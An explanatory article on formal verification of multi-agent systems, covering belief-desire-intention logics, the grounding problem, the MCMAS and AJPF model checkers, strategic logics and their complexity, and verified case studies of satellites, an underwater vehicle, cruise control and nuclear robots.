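# Formal verification of multi-agent systems: logics of agency, model checking and learned agents

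## How can an agent's beliefs and intentions be written as a specification?

Formal verification of multi-agent systems is a branch of computer science that uses logic to prove that autonomous programs behave as their designers require. An agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions. A space probe that replans its own manoeuvres is a clear example, and a thermostat is a borderline one. A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse or trading programs on a market. Much of the research appears at AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, which grew out of three smaller meetings in 2002.

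A specification is a logical formula stating what a system must or must not do, such as that two robots must never occupy the same square of floor. A model is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a model satisfies a specification. The result applies to the running program only if the model describes that program correctly.

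Most software specifications mention variables and outputs. Researchers on agents also wanted to write about beliefs and intentions, because a program that plans ahead is easier to describe in those terms. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription carries the same information as it would about a person. Most of the field adopted the belief-desire-intention (BDI) account, which describes agents by what they believe, want and have committed themselves to. It comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions are more than strong desires. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) illustrates the difference with a lecturer who has to speak in Amsterdam. Once the lecturer intends to drive there, looking up trains is no longer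 rational, though it was before. People and programs keep to their intentions because they don't have time to work out the best plan afresh at every moment.

### Possible worlds and time

In possible-worlds semantics, an agent believes p exactly when p holds in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose a woman has paid for a parcel but does not know whether it will come today or tomorrow. In some of the worlds she considers possible it comes today, and in the rest it comes tomorrow. She therefore believes neither that it will come today nor that it will come tomorrow, but she does believe that she has paid, because that is true in all of these worlds.

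Temporal operators express when something holds. "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later moment, and "always p" is true if p holds now and at every later moment. The woman believes "eventually the parcel is here" because it arrives in every world she considers possible, though she doesn't believe it will arrive on any particular day. She also believes "always, the parcel is paid for". Goals are defined in the same way as beliefs. An agent also has a set of worlds that fit what it has chosen to pursue, and p is a goal if p holds in all of them.

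### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), built intention out of belief, goal, time and action, and offered the resulting principles as specifications for artificial agents. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a compact version of it, which looks like this in plain notation:

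PersistentGoal(p) = Bel(not p) and Goal(eventually p) and [Goal(eventually p) until (Bel(p) or Bel(always not p))]

An agent is committed to p if it believes p is false now, wants p to be true later, and keeps wanting it until it believes that p has come true or never will. Both conditions for ending the commitment concern the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thinks it has locked a door can drop the goal of locking it and still satisfy the definition. An agent that keeps its goal forever also satisfies the definition, because "until" here does not guarantee that the commitment ends.

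The full definition has an escape clause, a further condition under which the agent may drop its goal. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who returns to the dormitory at night without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to, and so may drop the plan.

An intention to perform an action is then a persistent goal to have done the action while believing throughout that one was doing it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the agent knocks a switch with its elbow and the light comes on, its wider goal may be met, but it has not carried out an intention to switch on the light. For an intention that a state of affairs p should hold, Meyer and colleagues simplify the definition to a persistent goal that p, plus the agent's belief that it will act in such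 a way that p is true afterwards.

Defining intention in terms of other notions causes problems. Munindar Singh, whose criticisms Creel summarises, showed that an agent in this theory cannot intend the same action twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its object is currently false, so an agent that believes it has just turned a bolt cannot intend to turn it again. Singh also objected to a theorem that persistent goals eventually come true under certain conditions, because those conditions do not require the agent to try. Creel's thesis repairs the definitions, and Creel points out that working systems in industrial robotics and teamwork had already been based on the unrepaired theory.

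### Worlds that branch

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single line of events, so an agent that is uncertain about the future considers several worlds possible. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) instead made each world a tree with one past and many futures. They compare this structure to a decision tree. The branches at a chance node, which represent what the agent does not know about the world, become separate worlds, while the branches at a decision node, which represent the agent's choices, become branches within one world. The operator "optional" means that a statement is true of at least one future from the current moment, and "inevitable" means that it is true of all of them.

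Following Bratman, Rao and Georgeff also treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal, and gave it its own set of possible worlds. (Their 1991 paper uses "goal" where later BDI work uses "desire".) Commitment is then a separate rule that a designer can vary. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes it can succeed, and an open-minded agent gives up when the intention is no longer among its goals.

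These rules make it possible to prove theorems about whole types of agent. If an axiom is added that no intention lasts forever, a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded. If its beliefs are also true, it will actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff remark that this result is weaker than it looks, because the proof never uses the axiom linking intention to action and so holds even for an agent that does nothing. Their stronger theorem concerns a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs along the way. Even then, actual success depends on the agent's beliefs being true, which is a strong assumption for most programs in a physical environment.

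### Must an agent want the sunrise?

Anyone writing a specification in such a logic has to decide how the three attitudes constrain each other. An agent that believes the sun will rise is a good test case for these constraints.

One option is Believe⇒Desire⇒Intend, where an agent desires whatever it believes and intends whatever it desires. An agent that believes the sun will rise must then want it to rise and intend that it does. Cohen and Levesque adopt only the step from belief to goal, known as realism. *Notes taken from 'Reasoning About Rational Agents' (2000), by Michael Wooldridge* (2007), a reader's summary of a later textbook, describes this step as "accepting the inevitable". A simplified form of Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention can still count the sunrise as intended, though it should not. At night the agent believes the sun is not up, has the goal that it eventually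 will be, and keeps that goal until dawn, so the goal is persistent. If the agent also believes it will be making coffee as the sun comes up, it believes it will perform an action after which the sun is up, and so it meets the definition of intending the sunrise.

Rao and Georgeff reverse the chain to Intend⇒Desire⇒Believe. They restrict it to formulas about options, because if it applied to every formula, nobody could intend to win a race without believing that they will win. Under the restriction, an agent that intends there to be a future in which it wins must believe only that such a future exists. An agent that believes the sun will rise no longer has to adopt the sunrise as a goal. Likewise, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt need not intend the pain, but can still act on that belief by bringing a painkiller. Rao and Georgeff argue that in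 Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent avoids intending a side effect only if it will at some point stop expecting it.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can believe the sun will rise without having that as a goal, but the reason is odd. Each world the agent believes possible must contain a goal world, which is a copy with some branches pruned away, and the sun rises in that copy too. The sunrise is not a goal only because the agent may also have goal worlds that match nothing it believes possible, including some where the sun doesn't rise.

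A weaker condition, which Meyer and colleagues credit to Sadek, requires only that goals be consistent with beliefs, so an agent may not believe p while having the goal that p be false. Extended to intentions, it also forbids an agent from intending what it believes will not happen. Our agent may want the sun to rise or not care, but it may not aim for the sun not to rise. This seems the safest default for a specification, since it excludes plain incoherence and little else. The disagreement is also partly about words. Meyer and colleagues observe that "goal" means something different when every world is a single timeline, because the agent then chooses among whole histories, and the sun rises in all the histories it can choose from.

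### LORA and the valve

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic covers one agent performing one action at a time. In *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000), Wooldridge introduced LORA, the Logic of Rational Agents, to cover several agents, their communication and their cooperation. LORA combines first-order logic, which describes objects and their properties, with operators for belief, desire and intention, branching time, and expressions for actions and the agents that perform them. Each attitude is labelled with the agent that holds it, so (Bel i p) means that agent i believes p, and attitudes can be nested inside one another. This expressiveness makes LORA hard to axiomatize. In a review of the book, Andrew (2002) observes that LORA has no complete set of axioms and is unlikely to get one, so there is no fixed list of rules from which a person or a program could derive every truth of the logic.

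Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, in a 2003 paper called *Towards a Logic of Rational Agency*, show what a specification in this style looks like:

(Bel i Open(valve32)) ⇒ (Int i (Bel j Open(valve32)))

A specification can state that if agent i believes valve 32 is open, then i intends that agent j believe it too. In terms of possible worlds, the first part means that the valve is open in every world i considers possible. The second part means that in every world that fits i's intentions, j considers possible only worlds where the valve is open. The formula specifies what i should aim for but not the means, so a program could satisfy it by sending j a warning or by switching on a lamp where j will see it.

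The formula can also be true whether or not the valve is actually open, and whether or not j ever finds out. Under the theories above, it needs an exception. For Cohen and Levesque, an agent can intend p only if it believes that p is currently false. So if i believes that the valve is open and that j already knows this, i cannot have the intention the formula requires. Rao and Georgeff's axiom that every intention ends causes a similar problem, because if the formula must always hold, i can drop the intention only by ceasing to believe that the valve is open. The obvious repair is to add "and i does not believe that j already believes it" to the left side.

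A duty to inform can also follow from a more basic notion, joint commitment. In an example from Levesque and colleagues, two drivers travel in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. If each intends only to do their own part, B may recognise a street and pull over, leaving A to guess why. Levesque and colleagues therefore define joint commitment so that a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved, or impossible, acquires a new persistent goal of making this mutually believed. The duty to signal before turning off then follows as a theorem.

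### Perfect reasoners

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge raise two objections to this style of logic. One is that its agents are perfect reasoners. An agent believes whatever holds in every world it considers possible, so if it believes p, it also believes everything that follows logically from p. If such an agent is told how the pipes in a plant connect and that valve 32 is open, it at once believes every consequence for the pressure downstream, including those that would take a real controller hours to compute. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff admit that their logic has this problem. In their logic it also applies to goals and intentions, so an agent intends every logical truth. They mention a weaker semantics that would partly relieve the problem, but keep the standard one.

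This is a practical problem for verification because a proof in such a logic can depend on a belief that the semantics attributes to the agent but the actual program never derives.

### The grounding problem

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's other objection is that the logics are ungrounded, meaning that there is no rule for reading beliefs, desires and intentions off a running program. This grounding problem might seem purely philosophical, because Rao and Georgeff later published a polynomial-time algorithm for checking BDI formulas against a model. The algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, which usually counts as tractable.

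But the algorithm needs a model as input, and nobody knows how to derive that model from the program. The temporal part is straightforward in principle, because the program's variables and instructions determine the states and the possible steps between them. A BDI model also needs, for every state, a list of the worlds the agent considers possible, those it desires and those it intends. Nothing in an ordinary control program determines these lists. Two engineers could draw up different lists for the same code, run the same algorithm and get opposite answers about valve 32. Each answer would be correct for its model, but neither engineer could show that theirs was the right model of the program.

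The Procedural Reasoning System, a BDI program that Creel describes, was first used for fault detection on the Space Shuttle, but there was no rule connecting the data inside such a program to the worlds in the logic. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) required such a connection, counting a theory of agency as computationally grounded only if it can be interpreted in terms of some concrete computational model. Researchers have met this requirement in two main ways. Interpreted systems define what an agent knows from its own local state, which gives up some of the BDI vocabulary but produces a model that can be computed. Agent programming languages keep the vocabulary and represent beliefs and intentions as explicit data structures in the program, where a checker can look them up.

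## How does a model checker test a system of agents?

An interpreted system avoids the grounding problem for one attitude, knowledge, by reading it off a program's variables. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe a model checker of that name that takes such systems as input. For each agent, an engineer specifies four things:

- its local states, which are the possible values of its own variables
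- its actions
- its protocol, which lists the actions it may choose from in each local state
- its transitions, which give its next local state, depending on its current one and on what all the agents just did

The agents' surroundings count as one more agent, called the environment. A global state combines one local state for each agent with one for the environment. The model consists of all the global states the system can reach from its initial states.

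Suppose, for example, that a safe has two keys on its keypad, 0 and 1, one of which is the code. Pressing that key opens the safe, and pressing the other locks it for good. The environment's local state contains the code, while the agent's local state records only whether the safe is shut, open or locked for good. There are two initial global states, one for each code, and the agent's local state is the same in both.

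An agent i knows p, written K_i p, exactly when p is true in every reachable global state where i has its current local state. In front of the shut safe, the agent knows that the code is 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, because its local state would be the same either way. This is still possible-worlds semantics, but the variables now determine which worlds the agent considers possible, so engineers who model a program in the same way must agree about what it knows. The agent is still a perfect reasoner, but it remembers only what its local state records.

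### Knowing what others know

Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate knowledge about knowledge with a sender that must get one bit to a receiver over a channel that sometimes drops messages. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it keeps sending acknowledgements.

Suppose the bit is 0 and the sender has received an acknowledgement. The sender can be in this local state only if the receiver has the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0.

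Common knowledge of p requires that both agents know p, that both know that both know it, and so on without end. A checker tests whether p holds in every state it can reach by a chain of steps, each linking two states that one of the agents cannot tell apart. In the example, the receiver cannot rule out that its acknowledgement was lost. If it was lost, the sender cannot rule out that the receiver never got the bit, and a receiver that never got the bit cannot rule out that the bit is 1. This chain ends in a state where the bit is 1, so it is not common knowledge that the bit is 0.

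### What a group can enforce

MCMAS can also check formulas in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed to describe what agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ p means that the agents in group G have a strategy that makes p true whatever the other agents do. The formula p includes a temporal operator such as "next", "eventually" or "always".

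Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. The carriage moves if only one robot pushes, and stays where it is if both push or both wait. Starting from position 0, the first robot cannot ensure that the carriage ever reaches position 1, because the second can copy every action it takes and keep the carriage still. But the first robot can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting in position 0 and pushing in position 2.

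### Working backwards from the target

MCMAS checks a formula by starting with the formula's smallest parts and working out the set of states in which each part is true. For K_i p ("agent i knows that p"), it finds the states where p is false and adds every state that agent i cannot tell apart from one of them. K_i p is true in all the remaining states.

To check "G can make p true eventually", the model checker works backwards. It starts with the states where p is true and adds every state from which G has a joint action that leads into this set whatever the other agents do. It repeats this step until the set stops changing, which makes the set a fixed point. For "always", it starts with the states where p is true and repeatedly removes those from which G cannot be sure of staying in the set. Both procedures must end because the number of states is finite.

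In the safe example, the target is the open state. The first round adds both shut states, because pressing 0 opens the safe if the code is 0 and pressing 1 opens it if the code is 1. The second round adds nothing, because a permanently locked safe never opens. Both initial states are in the set, so "the agent can open the safe next" is true.

Real systems have too many states to list one by one. MCMAS instead encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states as a yes-or-no function of those bits. It stores this function as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one bit at a time, with identical parts merged and unnecessary tests removed. In a three-bit example from Lomuscio and colleagues, the full tree has 15 nodes and the simplified diagram has 5. The reduction can be enormous for large sets, but it depends heavily on the order in which the diagram tests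 the bits, and a good order is hard to find.

### Strategies that an agent can carry out

The positive answer for the safe is correct under this definition of ability, but the agent can't follow the strategy behind it, which is to press 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1, because it can't see the code. A uniform strategy picks the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. The shut safe allows only two, "press 0" and "press 1", and each opens the safe in one initial state and locks it for good in the other. When a user asks for uniform strategies, MCMAS accepts a formula only if the same choice of uniform strategies makes it true in every initial state, so "The agent can open the safe next" is now false.

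If the code is 0, "press 0" is a uniform strategy that works, though the agent has no way of knowing this. Jamroga and Penczek therefore distinguish between the existence of a successful uniform strategy and the agent's knowing which strategy that is. MCMAS gives the sensible answer for the safe because both codes are among the initial states. If an engineer listed only code 0, MCMAS would evaluate the same formula as true, and the agent would count as knowing the code.

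Now suppose that the agent can also look at a display that reveals the code.

| Global state | Agent's local state | Press 0 | Press 1 | Look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut, code 0 | shut | open | locked for good | agent has read 0 |
| Shut, code 1 | shut | locked for good | open | agent has read 1 |
| Shut, code 0, agent has looked | read 0 | open | locked for good | no change |
| Shut, code 1, agent has looked | read 1 | locked for good | open | no change |

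The agent has three actions in each of three local states, which makes 27 uniform strategies. Exactly one of them opens the safe whatever the code is. In that strategy, the agent looks at the code first and then presses the matching key. So "the agent can eventually open the safe" is true for uniform strategies too, but "the agent can open the safe in the next step" is still false, because the agent needs that step to look.

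Working backwards does not find uniform strategies, because it deals with each state separately, while a uniform strategy must choose the same action in every state that looks the same to the agent. As Jamroga and Penczek explain, a checker can instead guess a whole uniform strategy, delete every transition that the strategy rules out, and check what remains. Checking one guess is easy, but there may be very many to try. An agent with three actions in each of 20 local states has about 3.5 billion uniform strategies.

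### How MCMAS performed

The best-known test of MCMAS is the dining cryptographers protocol. Several cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out whether one of them paid without learning who. Each tosses a coin, shows it to the neighbour on the right, and then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. Two cryptographers see each coin, so if everyone is truthful, the number of "different" announcements is even. An odd number means that one of them paid.

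Lomuscio and colleagues checked a privacy property of this protocol: if the first cryptographer did not pay, then after the announcements this cryptographer knows either that nobody at the table paid, or that someone did, without knowing who. With 60 cryptographers, the check took 14.18 seconds, while two other tools, MCK and MCTK, did not finish within the 24-hour limit. MCK also timed out with 30 cryptographers, but MCTK handled 50 in 72 seconds.

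The "100 prisoners" puzzle was much harder to check. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light, which the prisoner may switch on or off. Someone must eventually announce, correctly, that every prisoner has been in the room. MCMAS confirmed that a known solution works, but Lomuscio and colleagues report results only up to 25 prisoners. That case took 8,682 seconds with the tool's default ordering of the bits and 6,083 with the best of the four orderings they tried. It needed only 196 Boolean variables, compared with 543 for the 60 cryptographers, so the size of a model's description is a poor guide to how long the check will take. In another test, a model with 40 racehorses took less time than one with 35, which Lomuscio and colleagues attribute to its more regular structure.

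These tests are over a decade old, and Imperial College London now offers a later release, version 1.3.0. Researchers have also used MCMAS on security protocols, business contracts between web services and an autonomous underwater vehicle. MCMAS produces a counterexample for many false properties, and a counterexample for a security protocol can be turned into an actual attack.

### Why the problem stays hard

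The main obstacle is state-space explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as variables or agents are added. A system with 30 Boolean variables can have over a billion states, and each further variable can double that number. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in every state. Jamroga and Penczek note that when strategies may depend on the full state, the time to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the number of transitions. But that number can be exponential in the number of agents.

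*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of model checking against the size of the description an engineer writes. A short description can define a system with exponentially many states, so writing down even one strategy can take exponential time. The paper proves that checking ATL with uniform, memoryless strategies is then P^NEXP-complete, correcting an earlier result that placed it in the class NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could verify a guessed solution in exponential time. A P^NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any problem a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could get the answer to any NEXP question in a single step. One such question is enough to determine whether a strategy exists, but an ATL formula can negate or nest claims that a strategy exists.

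Questions about a single step can be just as hard. Deciding what a group can achieve at the next step is P^NEXP-complete if the group's strategy has to work from every state its members consider possible. All these results concern the worst case, and a well-structured model may be much easier to check.

Model checking is harder when agents have memory. The strategies so far were memoryless, so an agent's choice depended only on its current local state. An agent with perfect recall can base its choice on everything it has observed. Jamroga and Penczek report that with perfect recall and incomplete information, checking ATL is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. The proof builds a model in which two cooperating agents, each seeing only part of the situation, have a winning strategy exactly when a given computer program runs forever. No algorithm can decide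 for every program whether it runs forever. The problem is decidable if each group in the formula contains only one agent, and a checker may still succeed on particular models with larger groups.

### Newer tools

Some recent tools avoid these limits by solving only part of the problem. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for ATL\*, an extension of ATL that allows more complex conditions over time, such as "each process can ensure that whenever it is waiting, it eventually stops waiting". The checker translates the condition into a game on a graph between the group and all other agents, then works out who wins.

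On a 257-state model of six processes competing for a shared resource, the tool ATL\*AS took 21.4 seconds, while an extension of MCMAS took almost 17 hours. The MCMAS extension was faster with only two processes. For runs that end after a fixed number of steps, ATL\*AS handled over three million states in less than an hour and a half.

The tool assumes that every agent sees the full state. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled two defenders protecting five servers from an attacker, a setting where that assumption is unrealistic. To keep the problem decidable, they let each defender take only the actions that its current level of suspicion justified. Their results therefore depend on how well these rules approximate what a defender could really see.

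Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use a language model to guess strategies. Each strategy is a short list of rules, such as "if the door is open, go through; otherwise wait", with a limit on the total length of the conditions. The language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a strategy based on a description of the system, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, the language model may get the reason and another try. Wrong guesses slow the search but can't lead to a false proof.

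Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 problems and report 92% accuracy on the 1,411 used for evaluation. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected, and in 72 it found none although one seemed to exist. Some of those 72 may not be mistakes, because the test for whether a strategy existed ignored the length limit. The method handled a system with 50 states and a group of 11 agents in about 200 seconds, while an existing exhaustive search tool timed out at 14 states. On very small systems the exhaustive tool was much faster.

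Only positive answers come with a certificate. If the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist. An ordinary ATL check can sometimes rule this out by showing that no strategy of any length works, which means that no short one does.

### When the other agents have goals of their own

ATL allows for any behaviour by the other agents, which is often too pessimistic. A warehouse robot cannot guarantee getting through a corridor if another robot could stand there forever, but a robot with its own deliveries to make has a reason to move on. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) describes rational verification as a counterpart to model checking. It considers only behaviour in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone. A tool called EVE, presented in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez,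 Najib and colleagues, 2020), can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. If the agents' goals are arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes single runs of a system, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially, and with incomplete information it is undecidable. Gutierrez and colleagues show that restricting the goals to simpler forms, such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming", reduces the complexity considerably. The engineer also has to supply every agent's goals, and may have to guess them for agents that someone else built. Even if the goals are right, the result does not cover an agent that fails to play its equilibrium strategy because of a bug or a miscalculation.

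## What has been proved about programmed autonomous systems?

Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis have used agent programming languages, which avoid the grounding problem, to verify software for robots, satellites and aircraft. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) divides an autonomous system into three layers, each checked differently. Engineers test the hardware in real conditions and analyse the control software, such as an autopilot, mathematically and in simulation. The third layer is a symbolic agent that makes the high-level decisions, and it is the only layer they formally verify. On an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to the chosen destination, and the agent makes a decision only if the destination changes or something goes wrong.

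This division makes verification feasible because the agent rarely handles raw measurements. A separate component turns sensor readings with endlessly many possible values, such as the pressure in a fuel line, into yes-or-no statements such as "thruster x is broken". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) recommends a similar design for nuclear robots, with neural networks used only for narrower jobs such as classifying images.

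### Beliefs that a checker can look up

Fisher and Dennis write their agents in a language called Gwendolen. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of things to do. For example, a rescue robot might have a plan triggered by the goal of freeing a trapped person. If the robot believes it has reached the person and does not believe the rubble is clear, the plan is to lift rubble.

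Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2013 preprint that a journal published in 2014, define each attitude by what the running program contains:

- The agent believes p if the language's interpreter can derive p from the stored beliefs.
- It has the goal p if p is in its set of goals.
- It intends p if p is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for achieving it.
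- It has just done p if p was the last action to change the environment and this agent performed it.

Under these definitions, two engineers who inspect the same running program must agree about what it believes. The agent is also no longer a perfect reasoner, because it believes only what the interpreter derives. But the definitions are much weaker than the ones in the logics of the 1990s. An intention is a goal with a plan attached, so an engineer who wants it to persist, as Cohen and Levesque required, has to check that separately. Beliefs and intentions also can't be nested, which rules out the formula about valve 32, where one agent intends that another believe something.

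### Every combination of perceptions

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks these programs. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, and AJPF runs it on a modified Java virtual machine that can save its state, return to it and try an alternative. AJPF therefore checks the agent's actual code, whereas MCMAS checks a model of the system.

Dennis, in a later paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a robot with two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The check has four steps:

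1. An engineer lists the perceptions that can reach the agent, here "obstacle" and "path".
2. The engineer writes a small Java environment that supplies or withholds each perception at random whenever the agent has acted.
3. AJPF runs the agent in this environment and, at every random choice, explores both outcomes.
4. AJPF compares the agent's beliefs and actions along each run with the required property. If a run violates the property, AJPF outputs it as a counterexample.

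Two yes-or-no perceptions give four cases at each step, and so 64 possible input sequences over three steps. The property is "if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop". If the programmer mistakenly gives the path plan priority, the robot drives on when it perceives both an obstacle and a path, but behaves correctly in the other three cases. Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors of this kind, where several things happen at once and the program has the wrong priorities.

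The random environment is built without assumptions about how the world behaves, so it includes sequences in which an obstacle appears and vanishes at every step. With no sequences ruled out, ten perceptions give 1,024 cases at each step and over a billion sequences over three steps. Many sequences lead to the same program state, but state-space explosion is still as much of a problem as it is for MCMAS.

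A successful check proves that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle, whatever perceptions it receives, but not that the belief is true or that the brakes work. A robot with a dead camera could drive into a wall and still satisfy the property, because it might never believe there is an obstacle.

### Rescue robots, satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot searching a three-by-three grid for a trapped person. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. To get from beliefs to facts, they assumed that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person stays still. They then used a separate theorem prover to show that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could keep moving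 to squares the robot has already searched.

A harder case was software for satellites flying in formation. The software had already been tested in simulation and on physical equipment. Each satellite has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The single-satellite properties in this table assume that the agent gets a flight plan when it asks for one and that flying the plan leads it to believe it is in position. The properties of the leader, which assigns positions to four satellites, assume that all four respond.

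| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| With failures possible in all three thrusters, it eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| With failures possible in one thruster, and always repairable, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
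| The leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

In the longest of these checks, AJPF explored about three and a half states a second. Dennis and colleagues call the technology "very *slow*", and they could not check the repair property for all three thrusters because the formula became too large. But the checks exposed mistakes that simulation and testing had missed, such as the original program's lack of a plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair.

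Their third case was a cruise control agent. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars obeying a rule about safe distances do not collide. The agent had other goals, such as driving at the speed limit and overtaking slower cars, which might have interfered with that rule. AJPF proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe. If the car calculates "safe" correctly, the agent follows the rule that the collision proof depends on. This is a better kind of property than the obstacle robot's because it requires a positive belief in safety, so a car that gets no information about the distance stays at its current speed or brakes.

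### A submarine that diagnoses its own faults

Autosub6000 is an unmanned research submarine that has travelled under an Antarctic ice shelf, out of contact with its ship and beyond rescue. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues translated an engineering model of the submarine into 27 agents, including its environment and a human observer, and added 13 possible faults, such as a low battery. MCMAS checked 85 specifications in just under two hours. The model had about 47 billion reachable states, far more than AJPF could visit one by one.

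One specification required that if the battery runs low and the submarine does not appear faulty to the observer, mission control eventually ends the mission. Another required that when mission control enters this shutdown state, it knows that the battery is low or that one of four failures in obstacle avoidance has occurred, but doesn't know which. Both specifications were true. This self-diagnosis is enough to decide whether to abandon a mission, but an engineer couldn't use it to determine what to repair.

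"Knows" is stronger here than "believes" is in AJPF, because whatever an agent knows in an interpreted system is true in the model. But the result depends on the model matching the submarine. Verification uncovered bugs, which Ezekiel and colleagues attribute to oversights in their own modelling.

### Would a regulator accept the proof?

Fisher and colleagues propose using such proofs as evidence for certification, in which an applicant must convince a legal authority that a system meets its safety requirements. The safety case for a crewed aircraft usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. A programmed agent doesn't require this assumption, because a checker can examine every choice the agent might make. Fisher and colleagues consider it most important to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. The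 authority could then attribute any remaining danger to a false belief or an unforeseen effect.

This seems right as a claim about evidence. The comparison with a pilot is less convincing, because authorities also test pilots' eyesight and flying skills, and an AJPF proof includes no equivalent tests. Fisher and colleagues accept that someone must separately establish how accurate the agent's beliefs are. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper from a research workshop, predicts that verifying perception will take a mixture of formal methods, simulation and testing.

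A proof can also fail to carry over to the real world because the environment in the check was too simple. Dennis describes a check of a cruise control agent that took 32 minutes and 17 seconds with random perceptions. It took 8 minutes and 22 seconds under the assumptions that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe. Real drivers may break these assumptions, so Dennis and colleagues turned them into a runtime monitor, a program that checks the perceptions during driving and raises an alarm if they violate an assumption. To test the monitor, they removed the safeguard that had let the software overrule the driver. The agent still passed the check under the assumptions, but in a simulation where the driver accelerated at will, the monitor detected the violation. The designers still have to decide what the car should do after an alarm.

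Other parts of a system need their own proofs. In a convoy described by Dennis, AJPF showed that a car never starts to join unless it believes the leader has confirmed. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, showed that by the time a car receives the leader's confirmation, the car ahead of the place it will take has already made room. Together these results imply that a car joins only when there is room, provided it never wrongly believes it has received a confirmation.

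Incomplete specifications are harder to guard against, because a checker cannot detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. Fisher and colleagues verified an agent for unmanned aircraft against three of the British Rules of the Air. One rule requires aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, and another requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make any turns to the left unless told otherwise. In their formalisation, these two rules contradict each other if an aircraft turning near an aerodrome meets another head-on. An agent can satisfy both formulas only if it never believes that both situations apply at once. Writing the rules as logic helps expose such conflicts, but it doesn't determine which rule should take priority.

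In a recent nuclear application, the property proved was much weaker than the requirement. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a Gwendolen safety agent to a wheeled inspection robot. The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so it proved only that if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. A robot that stops after hitting the obstacle would satisfy this property. So would one with a disconnected motor controller, because the program adds "stopped" to its beliefs straight after sending the stop command.

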